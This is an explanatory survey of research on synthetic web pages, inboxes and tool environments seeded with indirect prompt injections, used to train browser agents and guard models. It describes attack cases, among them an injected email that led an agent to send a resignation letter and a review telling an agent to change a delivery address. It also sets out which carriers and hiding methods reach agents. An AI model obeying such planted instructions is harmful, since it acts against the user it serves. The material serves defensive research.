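# Synthetic web pages with planted prompt injections as training data for AI agents

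## What is a planted injection, and why put one in training data?

A browser agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on the web for a person. Given a request, such as finding out how long a shop allows for returning a kettle, the model opens pages, reads them, clicks and types until it has finished. A computer-use agent does the same across a whole desktop. Most of what both kinds of agent read comes from strangers, such as sellers, reviewers, advertisers and anyone who has the user's email address. Any of these people can add a sentence telling the agent to do something the user never asked for. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, or injection for short.

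Developers now generate artificial shops, inboxes and documents to train models. They plant instructions in some of them and pair every one with an ordinary user request. Training on these examples is similar to how a bank might send its own staff fake phishing emails.

### How a stranger's sentence becomes an instruction

The phrase "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and at first mostly described people typing hostile text into a chatbot themselves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first description of indirect prompt injection, in which other people supply the hostile text through web pages or emails that an application fetches and passes to a language model. An attacker can leave the text on a public page or in a code repository and wait for someone's assistant to retrieve it, or email it to a person whose assistant reads the inbox. The researchers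 tested this on the chat sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on the page steered the model even when the user could not see them.

The weakness comes from the way a language model takes in text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed that problem by sending commands and values to the database separately, so that a value can never run as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's system instructions, the user's request and the text of the page as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and predicts what comes next. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fix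 the weakness completely, and counts training among the measures that make an attack less likely to succeed.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from testing of the company's browser agent. A model trained to attack the agent placed an email in a user's inbox with an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on that request, the agent came across the email, treated the instruction as authoritative, and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

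### What the agent observes

Different agents read web pages in different forms. *WebArena* (2023), a simulated web environment for developing and testing agents, offers three: the page's HTML source code, a screenshot, and the accessibility tree. The accessibility tree is a structured text list of the page's elements and their labels, which browsers already produce for assistive tools such as screen readers. It is much shorter than the HTML. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a single form field that takes up more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. Many sites label their elements badly, though, so developers often give the agent both the tree and a screenshot. Desktop programs may not expose a clean tree, so *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of computer-use agents, uses only screenshots for its main results.

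Which injections reach an agent depends on the form in which it receives the page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent working from screenshots has to scroll before it can use a button further down, whereas an agent that reads HTML or the tree may have that button in its input from the start. A hostile review at the bottom of a shop page works the same way. A comment in the HTML source never appears in a screenshot, and text inside an image may be missing from the tree, so converting a page from one form to another can accidentally delete an injection. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore had to check that each injection in the tens of thousands of attacked pages they assembled for *BrowseSafe++* survived as HTML, as simplified text, as a tree and as a screenshot.

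The form in which a model receives a page also affects how often it obeys an injection. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) took 100 injections from real websites and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that held them, each in four representations. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when all markup was removed, and in 1.1% with HTML. The researchers suggest that markup often reveals that somebody has hidden the text, while in plain text it looks like any other sentence. The raw server response had the lowest rate, 0.2%, partly because the models failed outright in 25.8% of those runs, mostly because the input was too long.

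### Why the agent cannot ignore the page

Telling the agent to disregard everything on the page would make it useless. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the page also holds the values and controls that the task requires. The kettle's return period is on the page, and so is the link that leads to it. Ignoring only the reviews would work for the question about returns, but would fail if the user asked whether buyers find the kettle noisy.

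The agent also cannot ignore everything phrased as an instruction. Shops tell customers to enter an order number or accept the terms before paying, and an agent that refused could not complete a checkout. The agent has to learn to use page text that serves the user's request and ignore text that someone wrote to replace that request. Hashmi and colleagues call this goal task-preserving robustness, meaning that the agent finishes the authorized task despite competing instructions whenever the task is still feasible.

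### What the attacker controls

Security work starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. In the usual threat model for prompt injection, the attacker controls some of the content that the agent reads, but not the user's request, the system instructions or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Hashmi and colleagues use this threat model and allow the attacker one injection per task.

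*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) limits the attacker more narrowly. In its copies of the code-hosting site GitLab and the forum Reddit, the attacker may open an issue, publish a post or write comments, but may not change the layout, create pop-ups or edit other people's words. The paper excludes these broader powers because somebody who controls the form fields on a shop's checkout page can collect credit card numbers without hijacking any agent. It also distinguishes an attacker who knows what the user has asked for, and can present the injected instruction as a step towards it, from one who must write an injection that works for any task.

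That restriction suits an attack on a trusted site, but it poorly describes who plants injections at present. Khodayari and colleagues attributed 80.6% of the injections they found in a large public web archive to the site operators themselves and only 1.8% to users' comments and similar posts. Most of these texts address crawlers and data scrapers, so they are weak evidence about who would try to rob a shopper's agent. Still, a training set that confined injections to reviews and comments would leave out site operators, the most common known source.

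### Training the agent or training a guard

A developer can either train the agent itself to carry on with the user's task after reading the hostile review, or leave the agent as it is and add a guard model, a separate model that checks whether what the agent sees contains an injection. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the guard as a function G(I, x) → {0, 1}, where I is the user's instruction, x is the current page as HTML and screenshot, and 1 means an attack. This guard runs alongside the agent and does not look at the agent's reasoning.

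Cao and colleagues prefer a guard partly because safety training can make an agent worse at its job. But a guard may block harmless pages, and since it reads the same hostile text as the agent, an attacker can write instructions for the guard too.

A model can recognize an injection and still follow it. Chen and colleagues asked fifteen models to classify a page and, separately, to carry out a user's task on it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page as an attack in the classification test. Recognition and resistance are evidently different skills, so one set of lessons won't do for both, and each training record has to be labeled with the skill it teaches.

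### How researchers keep score

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants, but studies count success differently. Evtimov and colleagues count starting the attacker's task separately from completing it, and found that OpenAI's o1 model started it in 85.7% of runs and completed it in 16.7%. In their tests with revised attacks, Chen and colleagues give the attacker up to 64 tries at each task and count a success if any of them works. A rate measured this way will be much higher than one from single attempts, so the two aren't directly comparable.

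Task completion is the percentage of user tasks that the agent finishes correctly. Researchers measure it on pages without an injection (clean completion) and on pages with one (attacked completion). Before Hashmi and colleagues trained it, their small agent completed 74.9% of tasks on clean pages and 48.1% under attack.

Neither measure can replace the other, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. An agent can also finish the user's job while following the attacker's instructions. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, this happened in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something in the user's applications. For a guard, the counterpart of clean completion is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless pages that it flags.

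### Three ways to train on such pages

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model an input x with a written target a, and adjusts the weights to make each token of the target more probable. Training minimizes −Σ log p(aₜ | x, a₍<ₜ₎), summed over the tokens of all the targets. The target for Cao and colleagues' guard contains the verdict, the location of the injection, the attacker's goal and a passage of reasoning.

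Preference training gives the model two responses to the same input and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Hashmi and colleagues describe a defence of this type called SecAlign, in which the better response follows the legitimate instruction and the worse one follows the injection.

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task without a model answer to copy, a judge or a program scores the outcome, and training makes the choices in high-scoring runs more likely. Hashmi and colleagues give a run +1 if a judging model accepts it and −1 otherwise. They compare several runs of the same task, so the agent learns nothing from a task it always solves or always fails.

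Fine-tuning needs a correct answer for every page, preference training needs a bad answer as well, and reinforcement learning needs a page that responds when the agent clicks. Much of this training uses fixed injections written beforehand, and attackers who adapt to the finished model have gotten past its defenses.

### Why not train on real attacks?

Real injections could be used for training, but those on the open web are scarce and repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses in the Common Crawl archive and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Only 13 tried to extract confidential data. Google scanned the same archive and reported in April 2026 that it had found mainly pranks, search-engine tricks and attempts to keep AI systems away, though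 the malicious category had grown by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Both searches undercount injections because they looked for known phrasings, and neither covered inboxes or private documents.

A company with a browser agent in daily use sees far more injections, so scarcity is mostly a problem for researchers without one. Chen and colleagues, several of them at the AI search company Perplexity, drew on pages that a deployed agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026 to assemble 32,187 attacked pages carrying injections from live sites. But when used unchanged, these injections succeeded on only 0.5% to 4% of tasks against the seven agents tested, so nearly all the training examples would be attacks the agent already withstands.

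Training an agent in real accounts would also be dangerous. Under reinforcement learning the agent must sometimes fall for the attack, or the score carries no information, and an agent that falls for one in a real account sends the email or deletes the project. Evtimov and colleagues built a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the sites, to avoid harming users or the live web. A sandbox also lets researchers reset everything and run the same page again, whereas live pages change. When Khodayari and colleagues went back in January 2026, about a third of the injections they had found inside the pages' HTML elements were gone. Captured pages may also contain private details, such as a customer's name or address. Chen and colleagues masked personal details and then had a language model replace names, brands and contact information with invented ones.

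Labelling may take the most work. Text that looks like an injection is very often an article about injections. Khodayari and colleagues could confirm about half of their 31,206 phrase matches. Chen and colleagues began with 1.15 million candidate pages, removed duplicates, had three models each judge every remaining page twice, and kept pages with at least four of the six votes, which left 5.3%. A page taken from the web also comes without a user task or a stated right answer, so somebody has to supply both.

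A generator works in the opposite order. Cao and colleagues start with a harmless page and a user task, then choose what the attacker wants and where the text should go. They have a model write the injection only after that, so the label is known before the attack exists.

### A worked record

Suppose a user asks an AI agent only for the return period on a kettle from a made-up shop. The kettle's page has a panel that gives the return period as 30 days and directs customers to enter their order number to start a return. Below the panel are three customer reviews. The third starts with a remark about the kettle, followed by an instruction to AI agents that, if followed, would change the delivery address in the user's account. The clean twin is the same page without that instruction.

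| Field | Attacked page | Clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| User task | Find the return period | Same |
| Fact the task needs | 30 days, in the returns panel | Same |
| Benign look-alike (harmless text that resembles an injection) | The shop's direction to enter an order number | Same |
| Carrier (the content that holds the injection) | Third review | Same review, instruction removed |
| Attacker's aim | Change the delivery address | None |
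| Desired action of the agent | Answer "30 days" and leave the account alone | Answer "30 days" |
| Desired verdict of a guard | Injection present | No injection |
| Sign of a successful attack | The stored address is different | Not applicable |

The twin keeps the model from relying on features unrelated to the attack. If attacked pages came from shops and clean ones from newspapers, a guard could score well by recognizing shops. Chen and colleagues pair their pages for this reason, and their twins keep the page's own harmless instructions. But removing text still leaves a small clue, because the attacked page is always longer. Cao and colleagues have a model write a harmless passage for the same slot, which in the kettle shop would be a third review with an innocent extra sentence. The twin matters just as much when the developer trains the agent. An agent that had learned to give up on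 any page with reviews would leave the delivery address unchanged, but it would also never find the 30 days.

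## How are the synthetic pages and sites made?

An HTML file and a screenshot of the kettle shop's page are enough for training a guard model. For reinforcement learning, the shop also has to work. If the agent obeys the hostile review, the site has to store the new delivery address so that a program can detect the change. Researchers make pages in six main ways, which differ mostly in how much of a working site they provide.

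| Method | What happens when the agent clicks | Main cost | Common fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a language model for single pages | Little or nothing | About one model call per page | Pages come out alike |
| Record real pages and add text | The recording replays | Recording and matching requests | Anything nobody recorded is missing |
| Code a replica of a known platform | The replica reacts like the original | Programmers' time | Few kinds of site |
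| Generate a site with a database | The site reacts and stores changes | Minutes to hours of computing per site | Dead links and impossible tasks |
| Predict each page with a web world model | The model writes the next page | A model call at every step | Details disappear or change |
| Open part of an existing task to an attacker | Whatever the original task allowed | A large stock of tasks | The attacker's edit can remove facts the task needs |

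### Single pages from a grid of topics and styles

The simplest method is to ask a language model for a web page and vary the request. In *WebAgentGuard*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model of the same name entirely on such pages. They took 164 topics, such as dentistry and fantasy sports, from SimilarWeb, a company that ranks websites. They then had GPT-5 propose 230 visual styles, such as a 1990s home page and a chalkboard. For each topic, they filled in a fixed request for an HTML page in English 20 times, each time with a randomly chosen style, which gave them 3,280 pages.

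The grid has 164 × 230 = 37,720 combinations, so the 3,280 pages cover at most 8.7% of it, and slightly less if the random draw ever repeated a style within a topic. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because each style still appears on about 14 pages, and a guard trained on bank pages and on chalkboard-style pages probably doesn't need examples that combine the two. I am more concerned that neither topic nor style determines how long a page is or how much of it strangers have written.

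The grid does guard against the sites being too similar. In *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote websites for training agents, and the sites drifted towards one look and similar content unless each request named a business category and a visual style.

WebAgentGuard turned the pages into training examples by taking a screenshot of each one, stripping the HTML down to its visible text and having GPT-5 write a user request to go with it. It made the attacked version by inserting an instruction at a random position. The instructions came from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests for training chatbots. To confirm that the original pages were harmless, it checked five per topic, or 820 in all, and left the other 2,460 unchecked.

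The finished set has 1,921 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 3,454 for reinforcement learning and 1,000 for testing, with roughly equal numbers of attacked and clean pages in each. The total, 6,375, is just under twice the number of pages, so nearly every page probably appears once clean and once attacked. Chen and colleagues do not report dividing the set by topic or keeping both versions of a page in the same split, so the training data may include pages very similar to a test page, or even the other version of it.

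Training had two stages. In the first, GPT-5 wrote reasoning that led to the known verdict for each fine-tuning example, and the researchers discarded passages that gave the verdict away or reached the wrong one. They fine-tuned the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads text and images. In the second stage, the model wrote five answers to each example. An answer scored 1 if it followed the required format and gave the right verdict, and 0 otherwise. Training then weighted each answer by Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r), where rᵢ is its score and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the five scores. Answers that scored above the group's mean became more probable.

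The results below are each model's recall, the share of attacked pages it flagged. The last three tests use attacks from earlier work: pop-ups on popular websites, visible injections aimed at computer-use agents (VPI-Bench), and injections that try to extract private data (EIA). Other research groups devised the pop-ups and EIA, but VPI-Bench shares several authors with WebAgentGuard.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-VL 8B, untrained | WebAgentGuard 8B |
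|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test pages | 49.8% | 6.4% | 98.4% |
| Pop-ups on popular sites | 80.1% | 22.6% | 90.2% |
| VPI-Bench | 69.6% | 42.2% | 87.6% |
| EIA | 97.4% | 44.9% | 93.7% |

GPT-4.1 did worse on the synthetic pages than on the other tests, which suggests that these pages measure something slightly different. An Alpaca instruction is a harmless request in an odd place, and GPT-4.1 may not have classified it as an attack. WebAgentGuard's 98.4% mainly shows that it learned its makers' definition of an injection. On the other three tests, which are better evidence, the training clearly helped, although GPT-4.1 still did better than WebAgentGuard on EIA.

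The 8-billion-parameter guard also raised more false alarms outside the synthetic pages. It flagged none of the 500 clean pages in its own test set, but its scores on the pop-up test imply that it flagged about 8% of the harmless pages there. If such errors were independent, an agent reading ten pages per task would encounter at least one false alarm in more than half of its tasks. The loss was smaller when the researchers ran agents with the guard on two of WebArena's sites. Task success fell slightly, with a larger drop on the shop, where tasks take more steps.

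Most of the improvement came from the first stage, fine-tuning on fewer than 2,000 synthetic examples, which raised the larger model's recall on VPI-Bench from 42.2% to 84.3%. Reinforcement learning then added another 3.3 points. Without fine-tuning, reinforcement learning did not improve this model, because the model never produced the required format and every answer scored zero. In some of the remaining failures, the guard first detected the injected instruction but reasoned its way to the opposite verdict a few steps later.

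The method takes little work because it doesn't require building a working site behind the page. Without one, however, it cannot train an agent to finish a multi-step task while under attack.

### Recorded pages with added text

Developers can capture the clutter of real websites by recording them. For part of WARD's training set, Cao and colleagues saved pages from popular sites and added pop-ups, banners and similar elements. A saved page is enough for their guard, but an agent needs a recording it can click through. Kar and colleagues at Apple made such recordings by storing all the traffic between a browser and a website during a visit. When an agent later clicks the same link, their software returns the stored response.

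Browsers rarely send exactly the same request twice because timestamps and session codes change with every visit, so a stored response no longer matches. Kar and colleagues had an agent record a visit, replayed it, and used the mismatched requests to write rules for which values to ignore on that site. They then cut off the network and kept only the recordings in which an agent could still finish its task, which left 15,600 environments with tasks.

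A recording contains only what the first visitor requested. If that visitor looked up the kettle's return period and stopped, the recording doesn't include the account settings page. An agent that obeyed the hostile review would try to open the settings and get no response, so the developer couldn't tell whether it would have changed the address. Recordings are therefore better for training guard models and ordinary browsing skills than for training agents to resist attacks that take several steps.

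### Replicas of known platforms

Programmers can avoid this problem by building a working copy of a familiar kind of site. They put the injection where strangers normally write, and the site responds to the agent's actions. WASP's copies of GitLab and Reddit work this way, and Cao and colleagues coded 20 platforms, including email and messaging services, for the other part of their data.

Free software makes some of this easier, because anyone can install a private copy. The test environment in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) runs the forum software Postmill, the file-storage service OwnCloud, the chat service RocketChat and GitLab on the researchers' own machines. The researchers also plant phishing-style emails in an inbox in the mail program Thunderbird. Any data an agent gives away is invented and goes to a dummy server on the same machines. The researchers use this environment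 to build and evaluate a defence for computer-use agents.

Replicas can also be simple. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition whose organizers made lightweight booking, content-moderation and approval sites, with injections in places such as sidebars and advertisements. The organizers used these sites to test agents rather than to train them.

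But each replica takes a programmer's time to build, so collections stay small. WebArena, for example, has five sites. An agent that trains on them may learn where the buttons are on those particular sites, and an attacker's comment will always appear in the same few places.

### Whole sites from a coding agent

Coding agents, which write, run and correct software with little supervision, have made it practical to build sites in the thousands. Kar and colleagues had Claude Code write 2,810 sites. Each request specified the site's category and style and a skill to practise, such as choosing a date. Claude Code took screenshots of each site and revised it until the site and its tasks worked. The sites store values such as the contents of a shopping cart in the browser, not in a database on a server. Running the sites locally cut the wait after each action from about 1.5 seconds to between 0.05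 and 0.15 seconds.

The same researchers compared these sites with their recordings by training a model with 8 billion parameters on one or the other. On Online-Mind2Web, a test on live websites, the model completed 28.6% of tasks before training, 35.3% after training on recordings and 39.2% after training on generated sites. The model trained on generated sites also scored higher on WebTailBench, a test of less common web tasks (33.5% vs. 30.2%), but slightly lower on the shopping test DeepShop (34.2% vs. 35.8%). A model can evidently learn browsing about as well from generated sites as from recordings of real ones. Neither kind contained injections, so the comparison doesn't show which would be better for teaching resistance to them.

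### Checking that a generated site works

A generated page can look right but not work. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 sites in six fields, from shopping to government services, with 15 to 30 pages each. A search program could find a way to complete only 48.6% of the tasks. The average site had 12.4 defects.

In one example, the user wants to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The product list shows a price of $24.99, but the mouse's own page shows $34.99. The add-to-cart button changes the page but not the stored cart. There is no cart page, and no button records an order, so nobody could buy the mouse even though each page looks plausible by itself.

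Zhang and colleagues sort such faults into four kinds:

- Structural defects include links that lead nowhere and pages that no link reaches.
- Semantic defects are faulty content, such as a price field that reads "TBD".
- Consistency defects are contradictions between pages, such as the two prices for the mouse.
- Feasibility defects are missing steps or controls that make a task impossible.

To see which kinds of defects matter, the researchers put defects back into working sites and trained an agent on them. Semantic defects were the most common in the original sites but often did little damage. Feasibility defects were rarer but reduced the agent's success the most, so the number of defects is a poor measure of how useful a site is.

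Their repair procedure starts by turning each site into a structured description of its pages, links, database records, tasks and the actions that may change stored data. Fixed rules check the links and data formats, and language models check for contradictions and missing steps. The software then repairs the defects, starting with those that cause others, and rechecks the affected pages. A task passes if the search program can complete it from the starting state in fewer actions than a set limit. Another program determines whether the task is complete by inspecting the site's stored data.

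After repair, 94.8% of tasks were feasible and the average site had 3.3 defects left. The full procedure took 18 minutes per site. Fixed rules alone took half a minute but raised feasibility only to 53.2%, and a single language model reached 70.4% in 12 minutes.

The 94.8% figure could be too high, because Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of search to guide the repairs and to measure the outcome. They therefore wrote a second search program, which found 92.9% of a sample of 720 tasks feasible. They also replayed 240 tasks by hand and completed 91.7%. Those figures are close enough to 94.8% to make the improvement credible, although the researchers did the manual replays themselves.

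The stored data also lets them reward the agent at every step:

r = 1[C = 1] + 0.5(Ψ′ − Ψ) − 0.2ε − 0.01

The first term is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Ψ is the weighted share of intermediate conditions, such as having the right product in the cart, that hold before the step, and Ψ′ is the share afterwards. A page that only looks finished does not count as progress. ε is 1 if the site rejects an invalid change to its data, and the last term is a small penalty for each step.

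Zhang and colleagues trained a very small agent, with fewer than 10 million parameters, and tested it on three outside benchmarks: WebShop, a simulated shop; MiniWoB++, a collection of short browser exercises; and 180 tasks from WebArena that an agent can do from page text alone.

| Training sites | WebArena subset | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired, reward only at the end | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
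| Repaired, reward at every step | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

Success rose on all three, partly because rewards were more frequent. The gain was smallest on WebArena, which resembles the training sites least, and 18.6% is still a low score on a selected set of tasks.

### Recreating real websites

A coding agent can imitate an existing shop instead of inventing one. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) gave a coding agent screenshots of a real site and had it write a working version with its own database. The agent then opened the site in a browser, looked for bugs and fixed them. Making a site and about 50 tasks for it took an average of 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60.

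Each task comes with a short program that works out the correct answer from the database. On a copy of an apartment-listing site, for example, one task is to find the cheapest listing in Columbus, Ohio. The program runs the same search and stores the name and price, and the agent's answer has to match them. A language model therefore doesn't have to judge whether the agent succeeded.

Four graduate students checked the results in pairs, with 15 examples per pair. Basic functions worked 90% of the time, ranging from 81% for search to 100% for navigation. The students could carry out 90% of the tasks as written, but the checking program judged completion correctly in only 76% of cases. It usually failed because resetting a site filled its database with different random data, so the stored answer no longer applied. Chae and colleagues found that running the program again after a reset fixes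 such errors. These percentages are rough because they come from only 30 examples.

The researchers list 149 sites, but their analysis of failures covers only 136. Of those, 39 did not work, and the researchers trained on the remaining 97. The most common problems were missing start-up scripts and failed task generation. Sites built around video or PDF files were harder to copy, though a dummy file can often replace the real one.

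Chae and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on the models' own successful attempts. On WebArena-Lite, a shorter version of WebArena, Qwen3-4B rose from 7.9% to 13.9% and Llama-3.2-3B from 3.0% to 12.7%. On 220 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, Qwen3-4B rose from 13.2% to 20.5% and Llama-3.2-3B from 11.4% to 24.6%.

Both this work and that of Zhang and colleagues train agents to complete tasks, but neither plants injections or measures resistance to them. Their sites would be suitable places to plant injections. *ToolHazard* (2026) already does the equivalent for agents that call software tools, in generated environments that pass an automated inspection, but it does not cover browser agents.

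### Predicted pages and borrowed tasks

A web world model takes the pages so far and the agent's latest action, and writes the page that would probably come next. It doesn't need a site, so a developer can make up any task and start at once. Hashmi and colleagues have their model write the injection into that page too, although it sometimes leaves out a button that the user's task needs.

Calling a model at every step is slow, however. Zhang and colleagues compared their simulator with one that had a language model produce every change. That simulator used about 22,400 tokens per attempt and completed 210 attempts an hour. Their own calls a model only when an action changes stored data, and rejects changes that break the site's rules. It used about 3,900 tokens per attempt and completed 1,820 attempts an hour, while matching the correct behaviour almost as often (96.3% against 97.1%). A version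 that never changed stored data used even less computation, but matched the correct behaviour only 71.5% of the time.

A company that already trains agents can also reuse its existing tasks, which gives it realistic work for the agent without building anything new. *GPT-Red* (2026), an account of how OpenAI trained an attacker model, describes tasks in which the attacker may edit one part of what the agent reads, such as the body of an email, a calendar entry or a banner advertisement. If the attacker replaces a whole image, the new one must preserve the facts that the user's request depends on. Few researchers outside the large laboratories have enough tasks to do this on the same scale.

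### Why a broken site spoils safety data

If the kettle shop gave its return period on a separate page and the link to that page was dead, an agent could read the hostile review, ignore it and still fail the task. Anyone who scored only task completion might record this failure as a successful attack. Training on that record would penalize the agent even though it had done nothing wrong.

Zhang and colleagues' search found no solution for 51.4% of the tasks on their unrepaired sites. If every failed task counted as a successful attack, even a perfect agent would appear to have been attacked successfully on those tasks, even if no injection had been planted. On the repaired sites, this would happen on 5.2% of tasks. Hashmi and colleagues avoid most such errors by counting an attack only when a run that succeeded on clean pages fails once the injection appears.

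Checking whether the attacker's goal was met, rather than whether the user's task failed, also helps. In the kettle shop, a program can check the stored delivery address. But a broken site can then cause the opposite mistake, where an agent that obeyed the review is recorded as having resisted. This happens if the button for saving an address, like the one for adding the wireless mouse to the cart, changes the page but not the database. A faulty reset could also cause a false alarm by replacing the address with a different random one before the program checks it.

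A developer therefore needs to know that both the user's task and the attack are possible. The search that Zhang and colleagues use for tasks could test both if it were run once with a program that recognizes a finished task and once with a program that recognizes the attacker's goal. Their method of explaining failures would also apply here. They first check whether the task was possible, then whether the site handled its data correctly, and attribute the failure to the agent only if neither explains it.

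Repairs can cause problems if they come too late. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *SynthAgent* that tasks invented from a single click often mention buttons or account settings that do not exist. In their system, a language model rewrites the task during the run, about twice per task, when something the task mentions is missing, when the task lacks a necessary detail such as a username, or when the agent gets stuck. An earlier system, Explorer, revised its tasks continually, 8.6 times on average, and 68.3% of its runs hit the step limit, compared with 6.3% for SynthAgent.

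Rewriting a task to fit the page makes sense on a harmless site, but if the page contains an injection, the model doing the rewriting could write the attacker's goal into the user's request. Obeying the attacker would then be the correct answer in the finished record. A developer can avoid this by finalizing the task on the clean page before planting the injection.

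## Where in a page, inbox or document are the injections placed?

Once the site works and the user task is settled, the developer has to choose a place for the injection. The choice affects two probabilities:

P(attack succeeds) = P(agent reads the injection) × P(agent obeys it, having read it)

Some studies measure only the product and others only the second factor, so their figures for the same placement can differ widely. A realistic training set must also place injections only where an attacker could have written them, a limit the formula leaves out.

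### Who can write where

The text on the kettle shop's page comes from several sources. Customers write the reviews, the manufacturer may supply the product description, an advertiser fills the banner, and the shop's staff write the returns panel and the footer. Inboxes and shared documents also mix text from different sources.

| Who can write there | Carriers |
|---|---|
| Anyone who has the user's address or account number | Email bodies, calendar invitations, the memo line of a bank transfer |
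| Anyone with an account on the site | Reviews, comments, forum posts, profile texts |
| People who publish through a platform | Product descriptions, job postings, README files (the introductory notes in a code repository) |
| Colleagues and invited partners | Team chat, wiki pages, shared documents |
| Advertisers | Ads and sponsored banners |
| The site's operator, or someone who has broken in | Pop-ups, notices, footers, HTML comments, page metadata |

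In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 36 carriers for their tests, including easily overlooked ones such as the feedback column of a shared spreadsheet and a letter from a landlord.

Researchers often use carriers from the last row without asking who could write there. *MIRAGE* (2026), which studies attacks through images, argues that pop-up attacks and the data-theft attack EIA both require the attacker to edit the page's HTML, which is rarely possible in practice. WebAgentGuard's makers used both attacks among the three outside tests of their guard model. The objection doesn't apply when the site's operator is the attacker, as with most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. Another 17.6% of the injections in their Common Crawl sample were in material that outsiders publish on someone else's platform, such as job postings.

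### Which placements reach which agents

An injection also has to survive the conversion of the page into whatever the agent reads.

| Placement | HTML source | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment or metadata | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Text that the page's styling switches off | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Text in the background's colour, or too small to see | Yes | Usually | No |
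| Alternative text for an image, or a control's hidden label | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary visible text | Yes | Yes | Once the agent scrolls to it |
| Text inside an image | No | No | Yes |

Most real injections are in places that few browser agents read. About 70% of those in Khodayari and colleagues' collection were in parts of the server's response that browsers never display. Just over half, 7,887 of 15,387, were in HTTP headers, the lines that a server sends before the page. An agent that works from a tree of the page or a screenshot never receives them, so if a training set copied the proportions of the live web, about half its examples would be useless for training such an agent.

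The same researchers loaded the pages that had injections in ordinary HTML elements. Of 4,608 injections, 2,703 were present but hidden, only 236 were visible, and most of the rest were gone. The most common ways to hide the text were to match it to the background colour, cover it with another element, or push it outside the visible area. Hidden text can fool an agent that reads the tree, because the tree lists the words but not their colour. Among the visible injections, 69% were at the top left of the page, and hardly any were in sidebars or footers.

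Injections in hidden labels should be considered separately because website authors write these labels for screen-reader users, and an agent may trust them to describe buttons accurately. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of detectors for computer-use agents, therefore has one set of attacks in these labels and another in text laid over the screenshot.

The tree also removes clues about who wrote the text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reproduces the tree of a forum page that contains an injected post. The attacker's sentence and the name of the forum software both have the label "StaticText". A person looking at the page would see the software's name in the site's header and the attacker's sentence in a stranger's post.

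The form in which an agent observes a page matters much less when the injection is in plain view. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) put injections in user-editable text on copies of six popular sites. Attack success varied very little whether agents received trees, HTML, screenshots or combinations of these.

### How ToolHazard finds fields to attack

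Choosing carriers by hand is slow when a developer has hundreds of generated environments. *ToolHazard* automates the choice. It is designed for agents that call software tools, but part of the method should also work for browser agents, since a review is also stored text that one person writes and an agent later reads.

The environments start from task descriptions in two public collections of tool-calling exercises. A language model infers what kind of system each task needs, such as a hotel booking service, and writes it as a Python program with records, rules and tools. Another model tries the tools with valid and invalid inputs, and a third judges the results. The researchers discard any environment that scores too low. Each environment costs about $0.59 to make, mostly for the testing and judging.

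They define an attack point as p = ⟨a, W, R⟩, where a is a stored field that can hold free text, W is the set of tools that can change it, and R is the set of tools that read it. To find attack points, a model first picks out the fields that accept free text, such as a comment but not a date or an order status. A model then examines each tool's code to see which fields the tool changes or returns. The software keeps the fields that at least one tool can change and at least one tool can read.

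An agent may not read every field it has access to during a given task, so the researchers run an agent on the user task without any attack and keep only the fields it reads. The attacker model adds the injection after the field's existing text, so the facts the user needs stay in place.

This requirement removes many environments. Of the 191 that passed inspection, the researchers set aside 140 for training and 51 for testing. The agent reached an attack point during a task in only 60 of the training environments and 28 of the test environments. The 60 training environments, with five tasks each and six styles of attack, gave 1,800 candidates. The researchers removed faulty attacks and those the agent would not have seen, which left 1,040. The test has 87 tasks, which take 15.6 steps on average.

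Programs decide the outcome by checking the stored data at the end of the run. For the user's task and the attacker's task alike, a model writes a list of K conditions and a short program to test each one:

Score = (1/K) Σ 1[condition k holds at the end]

Human reviewers agreed with these programs in more than 95% of the runs they checked. The method works because the attacker's tasks always change stored data. The programs could not detect an attack that only got the agent to include private details in its answer.

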